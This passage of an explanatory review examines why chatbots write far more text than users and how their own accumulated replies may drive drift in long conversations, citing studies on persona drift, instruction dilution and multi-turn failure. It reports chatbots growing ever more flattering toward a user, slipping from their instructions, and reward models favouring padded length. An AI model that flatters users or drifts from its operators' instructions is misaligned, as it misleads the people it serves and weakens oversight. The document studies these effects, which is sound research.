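# When the chatbot writes far more than the user: the text imbalance in long conversations and its effects

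## What is the imbalance, and how large is it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed messages using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Most people ask a chatbot a question or two and leave, but some keep a conversation going for days or weeks. In these long conversations, the chatbot normally writes many times more text than the person does. Because it bases each reply on the conversation so far, most of the text it works from is its own.

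In long conversations, a chatbot may contradict an earlier answer, slip out of the character its developer trained into it, or praise the user more and more extravagantly. The text imbalance is an obvious possible cause, but length alone could also cause these problems, whoever wrote the text. So could the content of particular replies, even if the chatbot had written no more than the user. Separating these explanations requires knowing what a model bases its replies on and how much more the chatbot usually writes than the user.

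### How a chatbot writes a reply

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. To produce a reply, the model takes in all the text the chat service supplies and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. A 400-word reply takes more than 500 of these steps, so halfway through its first reply the model is already building on its own output.

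The context is the text that the service supplies. It usually starts with the system prompt, the operating company's instructions for how the chatbot should behave. Stored memories may follow, which are notes or excerpts the service has kept from the user's earlier conversations, along with any documents the user has uploaded. The turns come next, in order, up to the message that now needs an answer. A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the chatbot.

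The model keeps nothing between replies that couldn't be recomputed from this text, though services often save intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. A chatbot that appears to remember what it said an hour ago has the transcript in its context. If somebody altered the transcript, the model would continue from the altered version, with no other record to check it against. Another company's model can even take over partway through. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times did this for an August 2025 article, which DT Next also ran as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of a conversation between a user and ChatGPT, each with fewer than 20 messages, and had each model write the next reply.

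Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and chat services often set a lower limit. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for the free version of ChatGPT, with room for about 12 pages of user input. System instructions, memories, the model's reasoning and the reply take up the rest. As a conversation nears the limit, its early parts may gradually stop affecting the answers, according to Digital Today, which also describes a separate cap on the length of a single chat thread. Some services replace older turns with a summary, a practice known as compaction.

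Starting a new chat does not always empty the context either. In February 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that reaches across chats and turned it on by default. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Times reporters that a fresh chat is "actually not fresh" because it pulls in material from earlier ones. Some of that material may come from what the chatbot wrote.

### Two ways to state the imbalance

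The output-to-input ratio is the number of words the chatbot has written divided by the number the user has written. The chatbot's share is the fraction of the conversation text in the context that the chatbot wrote. Both measures exclude system prompts and documents. If the ratio stays at R throughout the conversation, the share is R / (R + 1).

The best-known long conversation supplies a worked example. Over three weeks in May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from outside Toronto, wrote 90,000 words to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT wrote just over 1,000,000 words back. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of about 11. The share is 1,000,000 / 1,090,000, or about 92 percent. (Hill and Freedman also use the phrase "more than 1 million words" for the dialogue as a whole. If the million included Brooks's own words, the ratio would be about 10 and the share 91 percent, so the ambiguity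 hardly matters.)

When the ratio is already high, raising it further barely changes the chatbot's share of the text. Doubling it from 11 to 22 raises the share only from 92 to 96 percent. If the chatbot's own text influences its next reply depending on how much of the context it fills, most of the possible effect is already present at a ratio of 5 or 10, and more verbosity adds little. The ratio is the better guide if the user's text counteracts that influence, because doubling the ratio doubles the amount of chatbot text for each word the user writes.

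The imbalance is in the length of messages and doesn't show up in a count of them, because the user and the chatbot take turns. Over more than 5,000 exchanges, Brooks's messages averaged about 18 words and ChatGPT's about 200.

### How much of it can reach the next reply

The model never had all 1,090,000 words of the conversation in its context at once. At three quarters of a word per token, they come to about 1.45 million tokens. Hill and Freedman do not name the version of ChatGPT that Brooks used, but it was probably GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT that spring. OpenAI's developer page *ChatGPT-4o* lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT.

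It is less clear whether ordinary subscribers got all of that. A GPT-4-era version of OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 8,000 tokens for free users and 32,000 for the $20 plan, and Brooks moved from the free plan to the $20 one within his first week. In mid-2025, customers were still arguing about the true number in an OpenAI forum thread, *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025). One customer posted a message from OpenAI's automated support agent that gave a window of up to 200,000 tokens for some models. The same customer later posted a correction, apparently from a human employee, that gave 128,000 for GPT-4o on the $20 plan. Others did not believe the correction, and one reported tests that pointed to about 32,000.

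The table shows how much of the Brooks conversation would fit under each of these limits, assuming messages of average length. The last row uses a context window from 2026. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra when developers access it directly, outside the ChatGPT app.

| Context window (tokens) | Part of the conversation that fits | Exchanges | Hours of chat, out of 300 |
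|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.6% | 28 | 2 |
| 32,000 | 2.2% | 110 | 7 |
| 128,000 | 8.8% | 440 | 26 |
| 1,050,000 | 72% | 3,600 | 217 |

All of these are upper bounds, since the system prompt, the memories and the new reply also need room. Even if the context window held 128,000 tokens, which is a generous assumption, at least nine tenths of the conversation was outside it by the end. Something ChatGPT wrote in the first week could affect a reply in the third only if a stored memory preserved it or if Brooks or ChatGPT kept restating it. Brooks could still remember the first week, which is one reason to consider the text's effect on the reader separately from its effect on the model.

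If each side's message length stays about the same, the chatbot's share of the text does not depend on the size of the window. It is 92 percent in both the last 110 exchanges and the last 440. A larger window does hold more text in total, so more of the chatbot's old text can affect the next reply.

### Ordinary conversations are at least as lopsided

Brooks's conversation was extremely long, but the chatbot's share of the text does not seem to have been extreme. The most useful recent figures come from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,155 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to do two everyday tasks of their own choosing. Common subjects included trips, meals and business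 questions.

The median user message in this collection was 13 tokens long (about ten words), and the median reply was 561 tokens (about 420 words), or 43 times as long. At that ratio, the chatbot would write about 98 percent of the text.

That 43 probably overstates the ratio of total words, because it relies on a median, which is barely affected by the occasional user who pastes in a whole page. Such pages add a lot to a total. Jin and colleagues put the average reply at between 480 and 810 tokens, depending on how far into the conversation it came. The overall ratio would drop to Brooks's 11 if the average user message were between about 45 and 75 tokens long, and a minority of long pasted prompts could raise the average that far. Participants may also have typed less than usual, because each task had a ten-minute limit and they were writing notes on their own thoughts as they went. Planning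 a holiday with a chatbot may therefore not be four times as lopsided as Brooks's three weeks, but it is at least about as lopsided. Since thousands of harmless conversations share this imbalance, it cannot by itself explain the harm in a harmful one, though it might contribute once a conversation is long enough.

Ordinary conversations are short. The median conversation in ThoughtTrace had 8 turns, four from each side, or about 2,300 tokens at typical message lengths. Two older public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, have a median of 2 turns, a single question and its answer. Nearly 60 percent of WildChat conversations and over 90 percent of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations have fewer than 1,000 tokens. Jin and colleagues compare the collections only on total length, so their comparison doesn't provide a second estimate of the ratio of chatbot text to user text. Figures on the balance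 of words in conversations that last for weeks come mostly from individual cases like Brooks's.

ThoughtTrace also suggests that the imbalance does not grow as people keep talking. User messages stayed about the same length from turn to turn, while replies became slightly shorter, falling to around 480 tokens by the twentieth turn. The researchers warn against making much of that decline, because replies at any given turn ranged from almost nothing to well over 2,000 tokens. The chatbot's share of the text is close to its final level after the first reply, so a problem that appears only on the fifth day must have some additional cause, such as the conversation's accumulated length or a particular change in its content.

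The chatbot's share of the whole context, which includes the operator's instructions, does grow over a conversation. Suppose the system prompt is 2,000 tokens long and messages have the median lengths in ThoughtTrace. The chatbot's text then makes up 22 percent of the context after one exchange, 72 percent after ten, and 91 percent after fifty. Over those fifty exchanges, the system prompt stays unchanged, but its share falls from more than three quarters of the context to about 7 percent.

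### Why chatbots write so much

Chatbots write more than users partly because of how companies train them. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually has people or another model compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. If the judges tend to prefer longer answers, or if the reward model learns to use length as a proxy for quality, the chatbot learns to write more.

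There is good evidence of a lean toward longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier research. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models could learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text didn't help. Chiang and Lee found in 2024 that GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to prefer a long answer to a short one even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right. Hu and colleagues, however, concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, which would make some of the preference for length a reasonable preference for content. Uncertainty also seems to play a part, since Zhang and colleagues found that models were wordier and less accurate on questions where they were less sure.

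Borisov and colleagues then measured the avoidable part directly. Their test, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Sixty are empty or vague inputs, such as a lone "help", where the best response is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of computer code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds that baseline, or zero if it is shorter. Asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius, a model that answers "0°C" scores 3, because the baseline is the single character "0". A model that adds the Fahrenheit value and a remark about impurities scores 146. The overall index is the average of the three groups' median scores.

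The researchers ran 76 models, released up to the end of 2025, with one prompt at a time and no system prompt. A selection of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Overall index | Vague input | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
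| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The tersest of the 76 models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023. Newer models tend to be slightly wordier, but release date accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores (the correlation is 0.21). The developer's choices matter far more. Z.AI made both GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, but GLM-4.7, the later model, writes about a twentieth as much surplus text. Vague prompts produced some of the oddest replies. Gemini 3 Flash answered a prompt containing only the number 42 with a short essay covering *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and Jackie Robinson's shirt. Messages like "ok" or "go on" are similarly vague, but YapBench did not test prompts in the middle of a conversation.

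But padding of this sort accounts for only part of the imbalance, and a chatbot trained to avoid it would still write most of the words. GPT-4o's 167 surplus characters are about 28 words, while the median reply in ThoughtTrace is about 420 words. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that most of a typical reply comes from what the person asked for. A person can request a week's meal plan in ten words, but the plan itself takes several hundred. When participants in ThoughtTrace described what they wanted from the chatbot, "step by step" and "detailed" were among the prominent phrases.

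## How could a chatbot's own text change what it says next?

Once a chatbot's reply is in the context, it can affect the next one in several ways. It sets a style that the model may continue, and it serves as evidence about what kind of character is speaking. It also makes the operator's instructions and the user's messages a smaller share of the text the model reads. These effects can occur together, but whether it matters that the chatbot writes ten times as much as the user depends on the mechanism.

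### Carrying on in the same manner

Documents tend to be consistent, and a model trained to predict text learns this. A page in French usually continues in French. A character who has gushed over somebody's last five ideas will probably gush over the sixth. So when the context contains several gushing replies, the model gives a higher probability to words that would begin another one, whether or not the user wants it.

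In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) had two small models write freely from pairs of opening prompts, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the opening prompt from the latest few tokens. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, wording or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81 percent accuracy for one model and 84 percent for the other, where guessing would give 50. But when Xiang placed identical text after both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language inside the model faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. The language probably survived in free writing because each new sentence followed others in the same language. The classifier test covered only three scenes, and some runs switched language partway.

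A chatbot tends to continue the patterns already in the conversation. Twenty sober replies make a sober twenty-first more likely, so a chatbot's own text can steady it as well as unsettle it. Something else has to start a change, such as pressure from the user or an unlucky choice among several likely tokens, but the chatbot's own text can then keep the change going.

The same habit causes a different problem when the text states facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records leave out what the expert knew. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks at random, so its chance of a prize is one half. But once its choice is part of the context, the model predicts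 a prize with certainty, because the opened box held the prize in every record it learned from.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Human writing resembles the expert's records because people who name a book's author usually know who wrote it, so their sentence is good evidence. A chatbot may have produced the same sentence by guessing. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the argument to language models, pointing out that after a model writes that Maxwell is the author, its next step starts from text that names Maxwell as the author.

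A chatbot can avoid mistaking its own text for evidence if it updates its beliefs about the world only on what comes from outside. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a system to do this. Chat models receive markers that separate their own turns from the user's, so their training may have taught them part of this correction, but we can't determine how much from the theory.

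### Evidence that adds up

A simple formula makes the idea of accumulating evidence more precise. Take a hypothesis about the text, for instance that the chatbot in it is a flatterer. The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 percent. Each new passage adds its weight:

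log-odds after n passages = prior log-odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The prior is the model's starting point after training and the system prompt. The weight of a passage depends on how much more likely a flatterer would be than a sober adviser to write it, given everything before it. Praise that only a flatterer would write has a large positive weight. A correct sum has a weight near 0 because both characters would write it. Blunt criticism has a negative weight.

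Suppose, for illustration, that the prior log-odds are −4, a probability of about 2 percent, and that each flattering reply adds 0.4. The probability is then 12 percent after five replies, 50 after ten, 88 after fifteen and 98 after twenty. Each reply adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. An abrupt change in a chatbot's behavior on the fifth day may therefore result from replies that have accumulated since the first, provided the earlier text is still in its context.

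Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a formula of this kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its context without retraining. The researchers filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 short exchanges. In each, the user asked whether the chatbot would make a given statement, and the researchers inserted a Yes or No that always fit a chosen persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that persona would.

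The probability followed the same S-shaped curve. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The researchers could also move the starting point by shifting the model's internal activity toward the persona. The model then needed fewer examples to adopt the persona, just as it would with a higher prior.

In their formula, unlike the simple sum, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. With N examples, the accumulated evidence grew in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. Each further reply in a long conversation may likewise add less, especially when the replies repeat one another.

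This is good evidence that a run of assistant replies can shift a model's character, and that the shift can be sudden. But the experiment was much more controlled than a real conversation, where the user may object or change the subject and many replies have nothing to do with the persona. The researchers supplied all the answers, and every example fit the same persona. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

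### Instructions that lose their share of attention

The system prompt can also lose influence even when nothing in the replies contradicts it. A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention. For each new token, many units called attention heads assign a weight to every token so far, and each head's weights add up to 1. If a head spread its weights evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would receive P / (P + t) of the total. Its share would shrink with every message, even though it stays in the context.

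If a chatbot spread its attention evenly over the text, each part of the conversation would get attention in proportion to its length. After the fifty typical exchanges in the earlier example, the system prompt would get about 7 percent and all the user's messages combined about 2 percent. Real attention must be far from even, because chatbots do answer the latest message. Dilution can still happen, as long as the older text's share of attention shrinks somewhat as the conversation grows.

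In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed that attention decay causes chatbots to drift from their instructions within a few rounds. They also devised split-softmax to counteract the decay. It raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to match. With a power of one half, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent.

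Xiang measured how fast a prompt's effect fades by placing the same text after two different prompts and comparing the model's internal states. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as a power of the text's length, with an exponent between about −0.55 and −0.7. At −0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter. The difference shrank at almost the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed by one word, although it started larger for unrelated sentences.

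To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang boosted attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the text. In the last layer measured in the small model Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt faded much more slowly. An equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to cause much of the fading, at least in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and across about 2,000 tokens. Most of these models had no chat training, and a conversation that runs for days is far longer than 2,000 tokens.

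Attention weights are a poor guide to influence. Many attention heads put a lot of weight on the very first token, whatever it is, and draw little information from it. A system prompt that gets 5 percent of the attention may therefore have more or less than 5 percent of the influence.

A more direct test is to repeat the instructions and see whether the behavior recovers. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that repeating the full persona description reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent. That fits dilution, but most of the drift remained, so either it has other causes too or the repetition was too weak.

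Added text causes the same dilution regardless of who wrote it. A 400-word page pasted in by the user takes up as much room as a 400-word reply. The imbalance matters here only because the chatbot's replies account for most of the conversation's length.

Dilution and continuation can also work against each other. Xiang gave the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to answer only in French, then had an English-speaking user ask for a story one chapter at a time. The proportion of French dropped somewhat after the first of eight turns, but 78 percent of the conversations stayed in French throughout. The earlier French chapters may well have helped to keep the later ones in French as the instruction's influence weakened.

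### Does influence count by the turn or by the word?

Whether the imbalance matters depends largely on how the evidence formula weights each passage. Suppose the user in the earlier example objects to the flattery after every reply, and the chatbot writes 200 words each time while the user writes 20. If each message counts equally, the reply adds 0.4 to the log-odds and the objection subtracts 0.4, leaving them unchanged. If each word counts equally, the objection subtracts only 0.04, so the log-odds rise by 0.36 with every exchange. The table gives the probability that the chatbot is a flatterer, using the same illustrative numbers.

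| Exchanges | Flattering replies, no objections | Objections, each message counts equally | Objections, each word counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| 15 | 88% | 2% | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

The reply's true weight could lie in between. A reply ten times as long as the objection may not carry ten times the evidence, since much of it may only repeat the tone of its first sentence. If weight grew with the square root of length, the reply would count for about 3.2 times as much as the objection, rather than ten times, and the flatterer would become the more likely character at around the fifteenth exchange.

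Attention gives some reason to expect that the amount of text matters, because attention heads assign weights to tokens and a longer reply offers more places from which the model can draw information. But very short replies can also have large effects. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the questions were whole sentences and the inserted answers were single words. Those answers still shifted the chatbot's persona, although a "Yes" means something only together with its question.

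Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a single token. Armstrong placed either Yes or No in the model's own turn, then asked a different question about the same subject. One pair asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. In 21 of 22 models, changing that one word moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. (In the remaining model, one of the smallest, the figure was 71.)

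Often, though, a first Yes made a second Yes less likely. This happened for more than half of the question pairs in 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions. Some of this is consistency, since a person who calls chess a sport might well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction changed when only the system prompt changed. A first Yes raised the chance of a second in 12 percent of pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent, and in 81 percent when it answered as a helpful assistant. The effect of a chatbot's own text therefore has no fixed size, and even its direction can depend on the instructions.

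The model may also treat the two speakers' words differently. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had a user and a chatbot take turns describing fictional characters in four sentences each. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recover each character's trait from later points in the conversation. Characters described by the user persisted slightly more strongly than those described by the chatbot. They call the effect modest and suggest that chat training may have taught the model to make a reply depend more on the user's message than the other way round.

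This advantage for the user is small, and it was measured with turns of equal length. If the amount of text matters, a slight advantage per sentence would not make up for ten times as many sentences from the chatbot. The probe also detects information that the model may hold without using. In the same study, the model carried forward a copy of the previous character's traits but did not use it when answering direct questions about that character.

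Models also distinguish between speakers when they match style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had models take over one person's part in existing dialogues. The models' replies tended to follow that person's earlier turns more closely than the other person's, as the human speakers' replies did. The paper leaves open whether the same happens when a chatbot has nobody to imitate. If it does, the chatbot would mainly continue the style of its own replies, and long messages from the user would change that style less than a simple word count implies.

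None of these experiments shows whether the number of turns or the number of words matters, because none varied the length of a reply while keeping its message the same. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same series of claims as their own earlier turns, with each claim written in 20 words for one copy and 200 for the other, and then compare their answers. The longer version would need to repeat the claims without adding arguments, or the test would also measure the effect of content.

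### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

These mechanisms suggest three explanations for why a long conversation goes wrong. The first is length, where the model performs worse because there is too much text, whoever wrote it. The second is the chatbot's share, where its words outnumber the user's, so the user can no longer counterbalance them. The third is content, where particular replies contain errors, flattery or false claims that the model then builds on. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by editing a transcript and having the model continue from the edited version. In the table, "better" means the fault shrinks.

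| Edit to the transcript | If length is the cause | If share is the cause | If content is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the replies but keep their message | Better | Better | Little change |
| Replace the replies with neutral text of the same length | No change | No change | Better |
| Replace each reply with "Acknowledged" | Better | Better | Better |
| Delete the replies | Better | Better | Better, unless the model needs something in them |
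| Add neutral text to the user's messages | Worse | Better | Little change |

The simplest edits, deleting the chatbot's replies or replacing each with one word, are the least informative. They change the conversation's length, the chatbot's share of the text and the content all at once, so any of the three could explain an improvement. Shortening the replies is only a little better. If they go from 400 words to 40 while the user keeps writing 20, the chatbot's share falls from 95 to 67 percent, but the conversation also loses 86 percent of its text. To separate share from length, the total has to stay the same. For example, the chatbot could write 40 words per exchange and the user 380, instead of 400 and 20.

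Replacing a chatbot's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length is the best test of whether their content affects what it says next. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared short neutral replies with neutral replies as long as the originals. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares full conversations with versions that leave out the chatbot's side.

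Even if an experiment clearly showed that the content of earlier replies matters, their quantity could matter too. One flattering reply might have no effect while fifty might change what the model says next, as in the evidence formula. Testing this requires varying the number and length of the flattering replies as well as swapping them for neutral ones. Editing a finished transcript also leaves the user's messages unchanged, whereas in a live conversation a flattering reply can change what the user writes next, which the model then responds to as well.

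## Is the damage done by length or by the chatbot's own words?

Length is the easiest of the three explanations to test by itself, because a researcher can pad a text without changing the question. *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. This degradation does not require a conversation.

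*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models handle long conversations. Its benchmark, BEAM, has 100 dialogues between a user and an assistant, ranging from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions about each. Language models wrote both sides from a storyline, and people checked the questions. Some questions ask for a detail from long ago or for the order of events. Others test whether the model still follows an instruction the user gave earlier, or notices that two statements conflict. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for four models that received the dialogue itself, without a search tool or a memory system.

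| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Scores were low at 10 million tokens because none of the models could take in that much, so each got only the most recent part that fit. Qwen2.5-32B, which had a window of 128,000 tokens, must have had its input cut in the same way from 500,000 tokens on. For the other three models, it is fairer to compare scores at 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano lost about a fifth of their scores over that range, while Llama 4 Maverick lost nothing. GPT-4.1 nano scored higher at 1 million tokens when it got only the five exchanges most relevant to the question (0.30 instead of 0.19),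 so the surrounding text accounted for some of its low score.

All four models also did badly on the shortest dialogues. None scored above 0.06 on detecting contradictions, whatever the dialogue's length. A chatbot that misses contradictions is unlikely to detect its own, which matters for belief drift. But these are small or older models, and the larger ones available now may do much better.

Some newer models continue to perform well over a conversation of ordinary length. *PASK* (2026), a study of assistants meant to anticipate what a user needs, covers conversations of up to 60 turns, or about half an hour. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12. Claude Haiku 4.5's score slipped from 63.1 to 60.7 over the conversation, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 86.7 to 70.3.

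Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a much steeper fall. In each 100-turn dialogue, the model had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. Şenol set the difficulty separately for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared turns of equal difficulty. With the whole conversation in the context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. The replies remained almost as coherent and consistent with one another as before, so a user would have had little warning.

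When a program replaced the conversation with a correct statement of the current budget or stock, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. But this change simultaneously shortened the context, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the right figures. Şenol therefore treats it as a test of a remedy, and it doesn't establish whether the length or the model's own replies caused the damage.

### Trouble from the second message on

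*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the damage also occurs in short conversations, so length is not the main cause. The researchers split each of 600 single-message tasks into pieces they call shards. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take to have 60. In the sharded version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then gives the other facts one message at a time, and the model replies after each.

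The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per task, with another model playing the user. On average, scores were 39 percent lower than when the model got everything in one message. Models kept 95 percent of their original score when the same shards arrived together as a bulleted list, so the wording of the shards did not cause the drop. Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

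In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight shards. Both models were already much less reliable with two shards, and a conversation that short is very unlikely to degrade because of its length. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require combining several facts. The drop appeared whether or not the model could look things up in documents.

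Laban and colleagues think the main problem is that models answer too soon. A model that hasn't been told how fast the snowballs melt assumes a rate and gives a full answer. That answer stays in the context, and the model builds on it even after the user supplies the real figure. In the coding and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The other four tasks didn't allow this comparison because models nearly always answered right away. The difference in scores doesn't prove that answering early caused it, since the problems that models answer early may differ from the rest.

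Correct programs were 27 percent longer when the model reached them through a sharded conversation than when it wrote them from one message. One would expect this if the model kept patching its first attempt and never started over.

The most informative test in the study is one in which the user ends the conversation by repeating every fact in a single message. The researchers ran it on four of the tasks:

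| Version of the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All facts in one bulleted message | 84 | 91 |
| Facts spread over the conversation | 50 | 59 |
| Facts spread over the conversation, then all repeated at the end | 67 | 77 |

The last message in the third version contained everything the model needed, but the model still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when it got the facts with no conversation before them. Something in the earlier conversation therefore lowered its score. The cause could have been the model's own premature answers or the user's fragments, since the conversation contained both.

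### Do longer replies do more harm?

Laban and colleagues also came close to testing the imbalance itself. Every model had attempted every task ten times, so they sorted the ten runs by average reply length into five groups of two. This compares each model with itself on the same task. The user revealed the same facts in every run, so longer replies generally meant that the chatbot wrote a larger share of the conversation as well as more text.

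| Task | Score with the shortest replies | Score with the longest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Math problems | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Captions for tables | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries with citations | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Calls to software tools | 41.5 | 50.8 |

On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 percent higher than those with the longest. The exception was the task that involved calling software tools.

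This result is observational, so we can't conclude from it that a chatbot would make fewer mistakes if it wrote less. The length of the replies varied by chance from run to run, and whatever made one run wordier may also have made it worse.

Failure can raise the average length of replies. In the coding and database tasks, the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and answers tended to grow with each attempt. A run that kept failing therefore included more of the long, late answers, which raised its average. Guessing early could also be the actual cause of the failures and make replies longer too, because a complete but premature program is longer than a question about what the user wants.

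The scoring may contribute to the gap in the summary task, which is the largest. The researchers cut summaries to 300 words before grading, so longer ones lost some of their content.

Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies do harm because they contain more assumptions. If they are right, length matters only because each extra sentence is another chance to make a false assumption. A short reply with a false assumption would then do more harm than a long reply with no assumptions.

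### Taking the replies out

In a separate experiment, Şenol tested the effect of removing the chatbot's messages, using 48 of the sharded math problems. At each turn, the model received either the full conversation or only what the user had written so far. The table shows how often it got the final answer right.

| Model | User's messages only | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 96% | 85% |
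| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 6% |

All three models did better without their own replies, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance. Mistral-7B had spent the earlier turns replying that it needed more information. With those replies in its context, it tended to continue the pattern at the last turn, even though it then had everything it needed and no false fact was involved. It answered when the replies were removed.

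Deleting the replies also makes the context shorter, so Li and colleagues compared short replacements with long ones. They replayed completed sharded conversations on all six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In one version, they replaced every earlier reply with the single word "Acknowledged". In the other, they repeated that word until it was as long as the original reply.

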